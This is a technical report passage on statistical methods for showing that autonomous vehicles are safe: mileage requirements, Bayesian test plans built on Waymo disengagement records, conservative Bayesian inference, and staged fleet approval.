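Besides test miles, the California DMV requires a manufacturer to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV does not prescribe a technical standard because it recognizes several approaches to safety and no single overarching standard. Manufacturers must explain which standards and methods they used and how their evidence supports the case, but they don't have to submit all of the evidence, which may be long and highly technical.

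This lets the DMV reject a vehicle that has driven enough miles but is unsafe. It also makes the decision depend on expert judgment, as in the EU, so two reviewers could disagree about the same record. The DMV can consult outside experts, and after granting a permit it can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies also face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged.

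If a manufacturer changes its software during the 50,000 test miles, even the weak limit of 60 crashes per million miles may not apply to the version that carries the public. The California DMV had proposed that manufacturers submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped this after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. The DMV can still request an updated description, and its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) adds the software version to the application form so that the department can trace risks to particular versions.

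### Turning either number into a test plan

The table sets out what each rule contains and what a regulator would have to add.

| | EU footnote | California, light vehicles | California, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement rate (m1) | 10^-7 deaths per hour, as an example | None | None |
| Exposure (τ) | None | 50,000 miles per phase | 500,000 miles per phase |
| Allowed failures (c) | None | None | None |
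| Result of a zero-failure test at 5% consumer's risk | Takes 30 million hours | Shows under 60 crashes per million miles | Shows under 6 crashes per million miles |

A fatality target without a required test lets a manufacturer combine different kinds of evidence, which is sensible when testing directly would take decades, but nobody knows in advance how much evidence is enough. A mileage minimum is easy to check and ensures that every developer gains some experience on the road, but developers can meet it without showing that their vehicles are safe.

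California could make its minimum a meaningful crash test for light vehicles without requiring distances as long as RAND's. About 900,000 miles without a police-reported crash would show, at a consumer's risk of 5%, that a vehicle crashes less often than human drivers. That is 18 times the current minimum for one phase, and a vehicle that crashes half as often as human drivers would still fail 78% of the time. To cut that failure rate to 5% while keeping the consumer's risk at 5%, the DMV would have to require about 9.5 million miles and allow 22 crashes. A large robotaxi company could drive that far, but the requirement might keep a small developer from ever getting a permit.

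## A Bayesian test plan built on Waymo's disengagement records

Bayesian statistics lets a tester count the millions of miles a developer may have already driven, instead of starting from zero. The tester expresses what is already known about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test result to get the posterior. Zheng and colleagues planned such a test using Waymo's disengagement records from California, so "failure" in this section means a disengagement.

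Their main plan covers 273,000 miles. They calculate an 8.6% chance that a vehicle that passes is at or above the requirement rate. But a vehicle exactly at that rate would pass the test 57% of the time. Both figures are correct, and they differ because of the prior.

### Two years of records

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report their disengagements every year since 2014. Until December 2017 they reported only monthly totals, but after that they gave the date of each event. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) cleaned the dated reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Of the 34 companies that reported disengagements in those two years, they kept the four that had tested most extensively.

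| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 83 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 593 |

The reports give each car's mileage by month, so Hong and colleagues assumed that a car drove the same distance every day of a month. They found almost no sign that some of a company's cars disengaged more often than others over the same mileage. This supports adding up the days driven by different cars, as Zheng and colleagues do. The cleaned records are now in a public collection of AI reliability data, described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025).

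### The growth curve behind the prior

Zheng and colleagues focus on Waymo because it drove the most. They describe its record with a Weibull growth model, a curve that software engineers use for programs whose faults are gradually being fixed:

Λ(t) = θ1 · (1 − e^(−θ2 · t^θ3))

Λ(t) is the expected number of disengagements by day t for a car that drives 1,000 miles every day. The curve levels off at θ1, and θ2 and θ3 determine how quickly. The curve's slope on a given day is the disengagement rate per 1,000 miles. Multiplying the slope by the daily distance, 0.21 thousand miles in the main plan, gives m, the failure rate per vehicle-day.

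Many values of the three parameters fit the record reasonably well. Zheng and colleagues start from nearly flat priors, combine them with Waymo's record, and draw 1,001 sets of values from the resulting posterior. Each set gives one plausible failure rate. The posterior becomes the prior for the next test.

Zheng and colleagues' main plan uses the constant-rate model, so the rate they carry forward matters a great deal. Waymo's average over the two years was 0.0174 disengagements per vehicle-day. Hong and colleagues fitted a similar curve, in which the rate fell by about half to 0.05 per 1,000 miles in November 2019, or 0.0105 per vehicle-day. The plan's requirement rate m1 is 0.016, so Waymo would miss it on the two-year average but meet it on the fitted rate at the end of the period. Zheng and colleagues do not say which day's rate they use, but their results are possible only with a rate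 well below the two-year average.

The choice of curve adds some uncertainty. Hong and colleagues found that the Weibull model fitted Waymo's record about as well as two other standard curves. A more flexible curve fitted better, but the Weibull curve stayed within the flexible curve's margin of error.

### Deriving the posterior risks

The Poisson formula gives the probability P(pass | m) that a vehicle with failure rate m passes a plan (τ, c). At m1, this is the conventional consumer's risk. A Bayesian tester instead averages over all the rates that the vehicle might have, weighting each by its prior probability π(m). The average is the acceptance probability:

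Acceptance probability = ∫ P(pass | m) · π(m) dm

The posterior consumer's risk follows from Bayes' theorem. The tester takes the probability that a vehicle is at or above m1 and also passes, then divides it by the probability of passing:

Posterior consumer's risk = ∫ from m1 to ∞ of P(pass | m) · π(m) dm / acceptance probability

The posterior producer's risk does the same for vehicles that fail:

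Posterior producer's risk = ∫ from 0 to m0 of (1 − P(pass | m)) · π(m) dm / (1 − acceptance probability)

Zheng and colleagues describe the acceptance probability as the probability of accepting a vehicle given that it passes the test, which would always be 100% if every vehicle that passes is accepted. Their formulas instead use the probability of passing the test, as do all the results below.

These integrals usually have no simple solution, so Zheng and colleagues estimate them by the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an integral with an average over random draws:

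1. Draw a large number of failure rates from the prior.
2. For each rate, use the Poisson formula to calculate the chance of passing the plan.
3. Average these chances to get the acceptance probability.
4. Add up the chances of passing for the draws at or above m1, and divide by the total for all draws. This is the posterior consumer's risk.
5. Add up the chances of failing for the draws at or below m0, and divide by the total for all draws. This is the posterior producer's risk.
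6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every plan under consideration.

This smaller version uses five made-up draws instead of 1,001. The plan allows 21 failures in 1,302 vehicle-days, m1 is 0.016 and m0 is 0.013.

| Failure rate drawn | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.013 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.014 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.015 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.017 | 46% | 54% |

The average chance of passing is 75%. Only the last draw is above m1, so the posterior consumer's risk is that draw's chance of passing, 0.46, divided by the total for all five draws, 3.76, or 12%. Before the test, the chance of a rate above m1 was 20%. The posterior producer's risk, calculated from the first two draws, is 14%.

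### The constant-rate plans

Zheng and colleagues considered tests of 200 to 3,650 vehicle-days with up to 50 allowed failures. At 210 miles a day, their m1 of 0.016 disengagements per vehicle-day equals 76 per million miles, and their m0 of 0.013 equals 62. They treat the posterior consumer's risk as the most important criterion and limit it to 8.6%. The table gives the three plans they describe in detail. Its last two columns give the plans' conventional risks, which are not in their paper.

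| Vehicle-days | Miles | Allowed failures | Posterior consumer's risk | Posterior producer's risk | Acceptance probability | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687 | 144,000 | 10 | 8.6% | 18.2% | 63.7% | 46% | 29% |
| 965 | 203,000 | 15 | 8.6% | 13.8% | 71.0% | 52% | 20% |
| 1,302 | 273,000 | 21 | 8.6% | 9.9% | 76.3% | 57% | 13% |

The longest of these plans keeps the posterior producer's risk at or below 10%. The 965-day plan fits a budget of 1,000 vehicle-days, and the 687-day plan allows no more than ten failures.

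Zheng and colleagues narrow the choice with a Pareto front, which is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. They compare only plans that meet the 8.6% limit, and their criteria are a low posterior producer's risk, a high acceptance probability and a short test.

The front contains exactly 51 plans, one for each number of allowed failures from 0 to 50. For a given number of allowed failures, a longer test lowers the acceptance probability and raises the posterior producer's risk, so the best plan is the shortest one that meets the limit. Plans that allow more failures have a higher acceptance probability and a lower posterior producer's risk, but they take more miles. The longest plan allows 50 failures over 2,833 vehicle-days, or 595,000 miles. Its posterior producer's risk is just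 under 2% and its acceptance probability is above 90%.

A regulator should be wary of treating a high acceptance probability as a merit. Developers want to pass, but if the prior includes many poor vehicles, a good test should fail many of them.

The plans on the front also become more lenient as they get longer. A vehicle exactly at m1 passes the 687-day plan 46% of the time and the 2,833-day plan 78% of the time. The longest plan allows 50 failures in 2,833 days, a measured rate 10% above the requirement. The posterior consumer's risk can stay at 8.6% because a long test fails nearly all vehicles far above m1, and the prior puts relatively little probability just above it.

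### How 57% and 8.6% can both be right

The 57% applies to a vehicle exactly at m1, whatever the prior, while the 8.6% also depends on how common vehicles at or above m1 were before the test.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles have true failure rates distributed according to the prior. Under the 1,302-day plan, about 763 pass, and 8.6% of those, or 66, have true rates at or above m1. The other 237 fail, and 9.9% of those, or 23, have true rates at or below m0.

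These results also limit how many of the 1,000 vehicles could have been at or above m1. A vehicle at or above m1 has at most a 57% chance of passing, so there must have been at least 115 of them for 66 to pass. The same calculation for the 687-day plan raises the minimum to 119. The maximum is 280, which is the 66 that passed plus all the failed vehicles above m0.

The prior therefore gave a 72% to 88% probability that the vehicle was below m1 before the test began. Passing the test raised that probability to 91.4%. Most of the assurance came from Waymo's earlier record, which covers ten times as many miles as the test. The test added little because a vehicle at m0 is only 1.5 times as likely to pass as one at m1.

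The next table applies the 1,302-day plan to other starting beliefs. In the second row, the tester assumes that Waymo's rate never changed and bases the prior on all 224 disengagements. In the third, the tester assumes that the vehicle is equally likely to be exactly at m0 or m1.

| Prior | At or above m1 before the test | Acceptance probability | At or above m1 after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth curve (Zheng and colleagues) | 12% to 28% | 76% | 8.6% |
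| Two-year average, no improvement | 88% | 43% | 82% |
| Equal chance of m0 and m1 | 50% | 72% | 40% |

A regulator who held the second belief would still think, after a pass, that the vehicle probably missed the requirement. Zheng and colleagues can't have used the two-year average, because it puts 88% of the prior at or above m1, as the second row shows, and their results allow no more than 28%.

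To hold both the consumer's risk and the producer's risk near 10%, a conventional plan with the same two rates would need about 2.2 million miles of driving and allow about 152 disengagements. The Bayesian plan needs an eighth of that distance. This saving is legitimate if the prior is sound, and ignoring 2.7 million miles of evidence would be wasteful. But the regulator has to examine the prior as carefully as the test, or insist on the least favorable prior that the evidence allows.

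### Whether Waymo's rate was really falling

The prior depends on an improvement that may not have happened. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same records by month. They estimated that Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month, but the uncertainty ranges from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. They conclude that the results for Waymo justify continued monitoring but not a report of progress. They found clear improvement for Cruise and Pony AI.

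Waymo's rate may still have fallen, because the data also fit a steady fall of 2% a month, which would have cut the rate by 40% over the two years. But a tester who isn't sure of the improvement should use a prior somewhere between those in the first two rows of the table, which would raise the posterior consumer's risk above 8.6%.

Pan and colleagues also found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as the Poisson formula predicts. Since individual cars hardly differed, the extra variation may come from something that affected many cars in the same month, such as new software or different routes. If the counts in a test varied as much, a vehicle at m0 would fail the 1,302-day plan about 21% of the time instead of 13%.

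Later records fit a growth curve less well. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, studied Waymo cars that started testing in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022. In a group of newer cars, disengagements caused by software became more frequent at first, then fell sharply after about six months. But the rate of disengagements caused by perception errors was nearly constant after the first 100 days, and the rate per mile rose for cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

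The Weibull curve can rise once and then fall, but the rate always approaches zero in the end. It would suit the software problems better than the perception problems. A planner could fit a separate curve to each cause. Software version numbers would make the forecasts more reliable, but Jäger and colleagues didn't have them.

### A plan for a rate that keeps changing

For vehicles that are still improving, Zheng and colleagues apply m1 and m0 to the average rate over the two years after the historical record, which they call the demonstration period. The test covers only the first part of this period.

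The calculation is similar to the one for a constant rate. For each draw from the prior, the tester uses the growth curve to calculate an average over the test, which determines the chance of passing, and an average over the full two years, which determines whether the vehicle counts as at or above m1. The printed algorithm for this case divides by the probability of failing, apparently by mistake, so code should follow the paper's formula for the posterior consumer's risk, which divides by the probability of passing.

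In the main example, five vehicles each drive 200 miles a day, with m1 at 0.0132 and m0 at 0.009 per vehicle-day. Zheng and colleagues raise the limit on the posterior consumer's risk to 13% because they expect a changing rate to increase that risk. The front then has 26 plans, one for each number of allowed failures from 0 to 25, and they describe three of these plans.

| Days per vehicle | Total miles | Allowed failures | Posterior consumer's risk | Posterior producer's risk | Acceptance probability |
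|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 157,000 | 11 | 12.6% | 14.4% | 70.3% |
| Up to 200 | Up to 200,000 | 14 | 12.8% | 10.6% | 75.5% |
| 252 | 252,000 | 19 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 81.0% |

In the 157-day plan, a vehicle whose rate stayed at 0.0132 throughout would pass about 65% of the time, so this plan also relies heavily on the prior. The plan assumes that the growth curve continues through the remaining 573 days, which nobody observes before the decision. If the developer then stops improving the vehicle, or a bad update makes it worse, the test would not detect it. A vehicle can even pass while it is above m1, because expected improvements count toward the requirement, so the public could be riding in it before those improvements are made.

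### Hamada's assurance tests

Bayesian test plans of this kind predate their use for self-driving vehicles. Wilson and Farrow's *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) outlines how the definition of risk changed. Classical criteria, such as the conventional consumer's risk, fix the failure rate at one value. In 1970 Robert Easterling proposed average criteria, which cover all products above or below a threshold. Bayesian criteria instead condition on the test result.

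The three definitions of consumer's risk give very different values for the 1,302-day plan. The risk is 57% by the classical definition, 8.6% by the Bayesian definition, and between 24% and 55% by the average definition, which is the chance that a vehicle at or above m1 passes.

The statistician Michael Hamada did much of the work on the Bayesian version. *Assurance Testing*, a chapter in a 2008 textbook that Hamada wrote with three colleagues, develops plans for pass-or-fail trials, Poisson counts and lifetimes. *Bayesian binomial assurance tests for system reliability using component data* (Hamada, 2014) uses data from earlier tests of a system's parts to form the prior for a test of the whole system. In 2020 Hamada extended the method to systems that are repaired after each failure and keep running, with either a constant or a changing failure rate. The 2020 work is the closest forerunner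 of the Waymo plan, and Zheng and colleagues credit it for both the Bayesian approach and an algorithm that finds test plans. Hamada's *A note on minimizing time assurance tests for repairable systems* (2022) deals with making such tests as short as possible.

Zheng and colleagues added the public driving records, the growth curve fitted to them, and the comparison of plans on a Pareto front. The review *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the result as useful for planning tests of AI systems with several goals. Since then, work on these records has mostly concerned the data and what a disengagement means.

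### What a disengagement measures

The plan's requirement has no link to human safety. Human drivers have no automated system to disengage, so m1 cannot be derived from a human disengagement rate. Zheng and colleagues chose 0.016 and 0.013 to illustrate the method. Passing the test shows, at most, that a vehicle disengages less often than a chosen limit.

Test drivers also influence the count. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that they started an average of 86% of the disengagements in California's 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them only out of caution. If a company had its drivers take over a quarter less often, its disengagement rate would fall by about 21%, enough to move a vehicle from m1 to below m0. That vehicle's chance of passing the 1,302-day plan would rise from 57% to 89%, even though its software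 had not changed and the test might have become more dangerous.

Disengagement counts can also miss hazards, because no disengagement is recorded if the car does something hazardous and the driver doesn't react. Pan and colleagues list this as a limit of the measure and warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe.

Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that data collected to monitor companies cannot automatically be used to rank their systems. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and differ in what they record. Zoox disengaged seven times as often per mile as Waymo, but it was testing in downtown San Francisco. The same objection applies to a prior, because a record from easy suburban roads is little evidence about how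 a vehicle will perform in a city-center test.

Still, disengagements may carry some information about safety. Simin Zheng, the test-planning paper's lead author, compared Waymo's monthly disengagement and collision rates in a 2025 JMP talk, *Exploring Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Months with more disengagements per mile tended to have more collisions per mile. The relationship was statistically significant but modest, with a lot of scatter. Harder routes could explain it, since they would raise both rates. Dividing both counts by the same monthly mileage could also create a correlation if the events don't rise in proportion to the miles. The evidence is too weak to justify converting a disengagement rate into a crash rate.

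Disengagements also mean something different when nobody sits behind the wheel. Jäger and colleagues counted 14 disengagements in 1.24 million miles of driverless Waymo testing, or 11 per million miles, compared with 83 per million in the 2017–2019 records. Better software may explain part of the drop, but these cars also had no test driver who could take over out of caution. A prior based on cars with test drivers would therefore be poorly suited to a driverless test.

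### California's move to other measures

The last annual report before California changed its rules covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The California DMV said when announcing it, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also leave out driving under deployment permits, so they do not cover a company's commercial service.

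The California DMV now counts events such as hard braking instead, along with the mileage a tester needs to turn counts into rates. Its February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second, with a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

Such an event suits a test plan better than a disengagement does. Instruments can detect it, and it depends less on a driver's judgment, although a test driver may still do the braking. Human drivers also brake hard, so a planner could measure a human benchmark and derive m1 from it.

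The same formulas would work for hard braking, but they would need a new prior, because Waymo's 224 disengagements give no direct estimate of how often its cars brake hard. The first planner to use the new reports will have to start with a nearly flat prior, and will need about as many miles as a conventional test until more records build up.

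## Conservative Bayesian inference and the value of earlier evidence

A regulator who relies on a Bayesian test plan has to trust every detail of its prior, including details that nobody has evidence for. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favorable conclusion. Any other consistent prior would support at least as much confidence in the vehicle.

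Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and others at City, University of London, developed the method for conventional safety systems, such as those that protect nuclear plants. Early versions covered only tests without failures. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended it to self-driving cars, which sometimes fail, and used it to answer RAND's questions again. In their main examples, a failure means a death.

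### Finding the worst prior

The assessor first states the failure rate that the developers aimed for. This goal replaces the design rate m0. The prior confidence θ is the probability, before any road testing, that the vehicle meets the goal. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the failure rate, because even perfect software could not prevent every death when a tire fails on a highway.

In the main example, the goal is a hundredth of the human death rate that RAND used, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The prior confidence is 90%, and the lower limit is one death per 10^15 miles.

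Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst one contains only two possible failure rates. If P(y | m) is the probability of y failures in the test for a vehicle with failure rate m, the lowest possible confidence that the true rate is at or below m1 is

θ · P(y | a) / (θ · P(y | a) + (1 − θ) · P(y | b))

Here a is the rate that makes the test result least likely among those between the lower limit and the goal, and b is the rate that makes it most likely among those above m1.

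The proof starts from any prior that satisfies the constraints and makes it less favorable to the vehicle. It first concentrates the probability in each range of rates at one suitable point, which leaves the conclusion unchanged. Probability between the goal and m1 favors the vehicle, so the proof moves it above m1. It then shifts the two remaining points to the rates least favorable to the vehicle.

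If nobody dies in the test, a is the goal and b lies just above m1. Solving for the exposure that gives confidence C, with the Poisson formula, leads to

τ = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (m1 − m0)

If the assessor has a prior confidence of 90% that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers and wants to reach 95%, the test has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.11. Each million miles without a death multiplies the odds by about 1.011, so they reach 19:1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in RAND's calculation.

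### When earlier evidence shortens the test

With a prior confidence of only 10%, the same claim requires 476 million miles without a death. The table shows the miles needed, in millions, for other prior beliefs, with m1 set to RAND's human death rate and 95% confidence throughout.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Goal: 100 times safer than human drivers | Goal: 10 times safer | Goal: twice as safe | Goal: 20% safer |
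|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 | 524 | 943 | 2,359 |
| 50% | 273 | 300 | 540 | 1,351 |
| 80% | 144 | 159 | 286 | 715 |
| 90% | 69 | 76 | 137 | 343 |

Earlier evidence shortens the test only if the assessor is fairly confident that the vehicle meets a goal well below m1. At 90% confidence, the goal has to be at least 25% below m1 for the conservative method to require fewer than 275 million miles. At 50% confidence, even a goal of one-tenth of the human rate is not low enough.

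No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. To make such a claim, the assessor needs evidence for a belief about those rates.

The shorter test is also weak by itself, with a conventional consumer's risk of 47%. Most of the assurance after a pass comes from the prior, as in Zheng and colleagues' plan.

The savings are more practical where the requirement is less strict. Consider a farm or factory vehicle with a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles. With 90% confidence, before testing, that it meets this goal, the test needed to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles falls from about 3,000 miles to 830.

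### After a death

The lower limit has no effect on the result of a test without deaths, but it has a large effect once someone dies. The worst prior then has its favorable 90% at the lower limit instead of the goal, and a death is almost impossible at the lower limit. The death is therefore strong evidence for the other possibility, a vehicle just above m1.

In the main example, one death raises the total distance required from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. A classical test that allows one death requires 435 million. If evidence justified a lower limit on the death rate of one in 10^12 miles, the conservative total would fall to 920 million. With no lower limit, one death would reduce the confidence to zero, and no amount of later driving could restore it.

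A developer may attribute the death to bad luck, leave the vehicle unchanged and ask to continue. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles without a death the developer would need to support its earlier claim with the same confidence. By their formula, a developer that had driven 69 million miles before the death needs another 1.5 billion. One that had driven a billion miles needs another 16 billion, because its longer record had supported a much stricter claim. For extremely long records, the extra distance approaches 9.2 billion miles, the average distance between deaths for a vehicle that just meets the goal.

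RAND also asked how far a fleet must drive to show a 20% improvement. Zhao and colleagues assume 43 deaths and calculate the miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Even with 90% prior confidence, the fleet must drive 79 billion miles. They compare this with RAND's 5 billion miles, which is for the weaker claim that the rate is below the human one. A classical test of the stricter claim takes about 6.4 billion miles, so the conservative Bayesian figure is about 12 times as large.

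### A new city or a new software version

A developer with a good record in one city may want to operate in another, or to replace the software. Zhao and colleagues treat both changes the same way. The assessor keeps the beliefs about the old city and adds φ, the confidence that the vehicle is no more dangerous in the new one. The worst prior then contains three pairs of rates, each with one rate for the old city and one for the new. In the most troublesome pair, the old city's rate is close to zero but the new city's is just above m1.

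Suppose the vehicle has driven 69 million death-free miles in the old city, with the same goal and prior confidence as before.

| Confidence that the new city is no worse (φ) | Death-free miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

The paper gives the last figure as about 170 million miles, more than twice the distance required in the first city, even though the developer now has more evidence. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor was 90% confident that the vehicle met the goal in the old city, but has stated only the weaker belief that it is probably no less safe in the new one. If the 90% confidence also applies to the new city, starting again from zero takes only 69 million miles.

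More driving in the old city reduces the miles needed in the new one only up to a point. With φ at 80%, the vehicle must drive at least 161 million miles in the new city, however long its record in the old one. Beyond about 360 million old miles, the requirement starts to rise again. A very long perfect record suggests that the vehicle is nearly perfect in the old city, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the 20% doubt about the new city.

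*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the confidence in the goal to both settings. Its example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The paper sets φ at 90%, based on the fall in the share of hazardous scenarios from 14% to 9%. With that value, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

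### Expanding a fleet in stages

Approving a vehicle for a few months takes less evidence than approving it for its whole life, and operating it during those months provides evidence for the next decision. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalize the common practice of approving vehicles in stages by calculating how likely the fleet is to complete its next stage without an accident caused by the self-driving system.

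The assessor states only P0, the prior probability that the system will never cause an accident. Suppose the fleet has driven a distance τ without one and wants to drive k times as far again. If the system does have a fault that causes accidents at rate m, the chance of a clean next stage is

(P0 + (1 − P0) · e^(−m(1 + k)τ)) / (P0 + (1 − P0) · e^(−mτ))

The method uses the value of m that makes this chance smallest. With P0 at 80% and k at 3, that value is about one accident per 2τ miles. A vehicle with a much higher rate would probably have had an accident already, and one with a much lower rate would probably complete the next stage without one. The formula gives 0.827 / 0.921, or about 90%, so the fleet can drive another three times its past distance with at most about a 10% chance of an accident.

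Bishop and colleagues apply this to test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometers (6,200 miles) a month. Their assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometers, which they describe as near the human average. Over short distances, this is almost the same as believing that no accident will happen. The table shows their fleet at each stage, and the last column gives the formula's result for that stage if the earlier ones had no accident.

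| Stage | Cars | Vehicle-months already driven | Vehicle-months in this stage | Highest chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Second month | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Third month | 9 | 4 | 9 | 9% |
| Next 4.3 months | 9 | 13 | 39 | 10% |

The risk to road users is most uncertain in the first month, when there is no driving record and the only protection is the evidence behind the assessor's 80% confidence in the system. The limits for the separate stages cannot be added together, because each assumes a different fault. The chance of an accident over all the stages is at most about 20%, which is the assessor's initial doubt about the system.

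These limits are far looser than the human standard. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have a 0.3% chance of causing a death over the last stage's roughly 242,000 miles. If "accident" means a fatal crash, a limit of 10% allows nearly 40 times that risk. The vehicle may be much safer than the limit, but the calculation gives an authority approving the stage no evidence that it is. Small fleets expose few people, and the program stops at the first accident.

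Each stage can quadruple the total distance allowed, so eight more stages after the first month would take the fleet past RAND's 275 million miles. But Bishop and colleagues trust their approximation for only about 100 vehicle-months, or 620,000 miles, because over longer distances even a vehicle that meets the assumed accident rate may have an accident. To go further, the developer needs new evidence for a lower rate, for example from simulation.

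A growing fleet also uses up its allowed distance sooner. With P0 at 92%, the fleet can drive five times its past distance at 95% confidence, so one accident-free year supports five more if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, and one year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. Quadrupling production after five years would cut the further driving time supported from 7.2 years to 4.5.

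In this version of the method, one accident removes all confidence in the system. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that the vehicle is far worse than intended. This version does not suit a large fleet, because even an acceptably safe vehicle will eventually have an accident. They think the method is best suited to mines, factories and other controlled places, where a simple safety monitor could plausibly never fail. For cars on public roads, it covers only the early stages.

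### Where the prior confidence comes from

All these calculations depend on a number the assessor supplies. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, on checks of the vehicle's safety subsystems, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They expect the strongest evidence to come from simple backup systems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by established methods.

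This can plausibly justify some confidence, but 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief. Bishop and colleagues themselves give examples of expensive, carefully checked systems that failed. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

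The result is sensitive to this belief. If the assessor's starting confidence should have been 80% instead of 90%, 69 million death-free miles would support 89% confidence instead of 95%. If it should have been 50%, the same miles would support only 68%.

In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange with Jones about RAND's calculation, Strigini argued that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to earlier confidence than to consider only the miles, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. But Strigini accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence before it. The argument justifies including earlier evidence, but it does not show that any developer has enough of it to justify 90%.

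Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal methods for turning expert judgment into probabilities, as analysts did in a major US study of nuclear risk. They accept that the evidence may not determine a single correct value, in which case the assessor should repeat the calculation with each defensible one.

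### Whether worst-case priors are plausible

The worst prior allows a car only two possible death rates, which nobody really believes. It also depends on the test result, so an assessor could not have chosen it in advance. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge both points but reply that the assessor need not hold this prior, because it only shows what someone with the same stated beliefs could have believed. An assessor who finds it absurd must know something more about the vehicle, and can state that as a further belief and repeat the calculation.

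This is a good answer when the assessor has evidence for the extra belief. Otherwise, ruling out the worst prior adds an unsupported assumption.

Such assumptions can greatly change how much testing is required. Littlewood and Wright treated every failure rate as equally likely in their reactor test of 4,602 failure-free emergencies. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, examined a claim about the next 46 emergencies that requires the same 4,602 under that prior. They kept only the prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate and looked for the worst prior that fitted them. In one version the requirement rose about tenfold, to 46,861, so most of the apparent reduction in testing had come from the original prior's exact shape within those ranges.

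A prior that is worst for one claim may be too optimistic for another. The two-rate prior above minimizes the confidence that a vehicle meets m1, but it does not maximize the expected death rate. After 275 million death-free miles in the main example, it gives an expected rate of 0.017 deaths per 100 million miles, while the worst prior for the expected rate gives 0.025. An assessor therefore has to choose the claim first and then find the worst prior for it.

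A more serious objection is that the method assumes the vehicle has a single failure rate. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2026) compared the conservative method with a model that accounts for different driving conditions, and the conservative method sometimes gave the more optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply that the method guarantees the most pessimistic answer only for a given statistical model and given evidence, and that the results would have been conservative if the calculation had also included the driving conditions.

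That reply defends the theorem but accepts Popov's practical point, which Salako and Muhammad's own results support. They studied a safety monitor that can either miss a danger or intervene needlessly. If the assessor knows which error occurred but has set a lower limit only on the two error rates combined, a single error permanently removes all confidence in the monitor. An assessor who doesn't know which error occurred can regain confidence with more successful operation, and so end up more confident in the monitor despite knowing less about the failure.

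They also relaxed the assumption that one outcome does not affect the next. An assessor who doubts this assumption gains confidence from failure-free operation at first, but in the worst case eventually loses it, because a very long record without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

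## Substitutes for miles in frequent events, simulation and scenario tests

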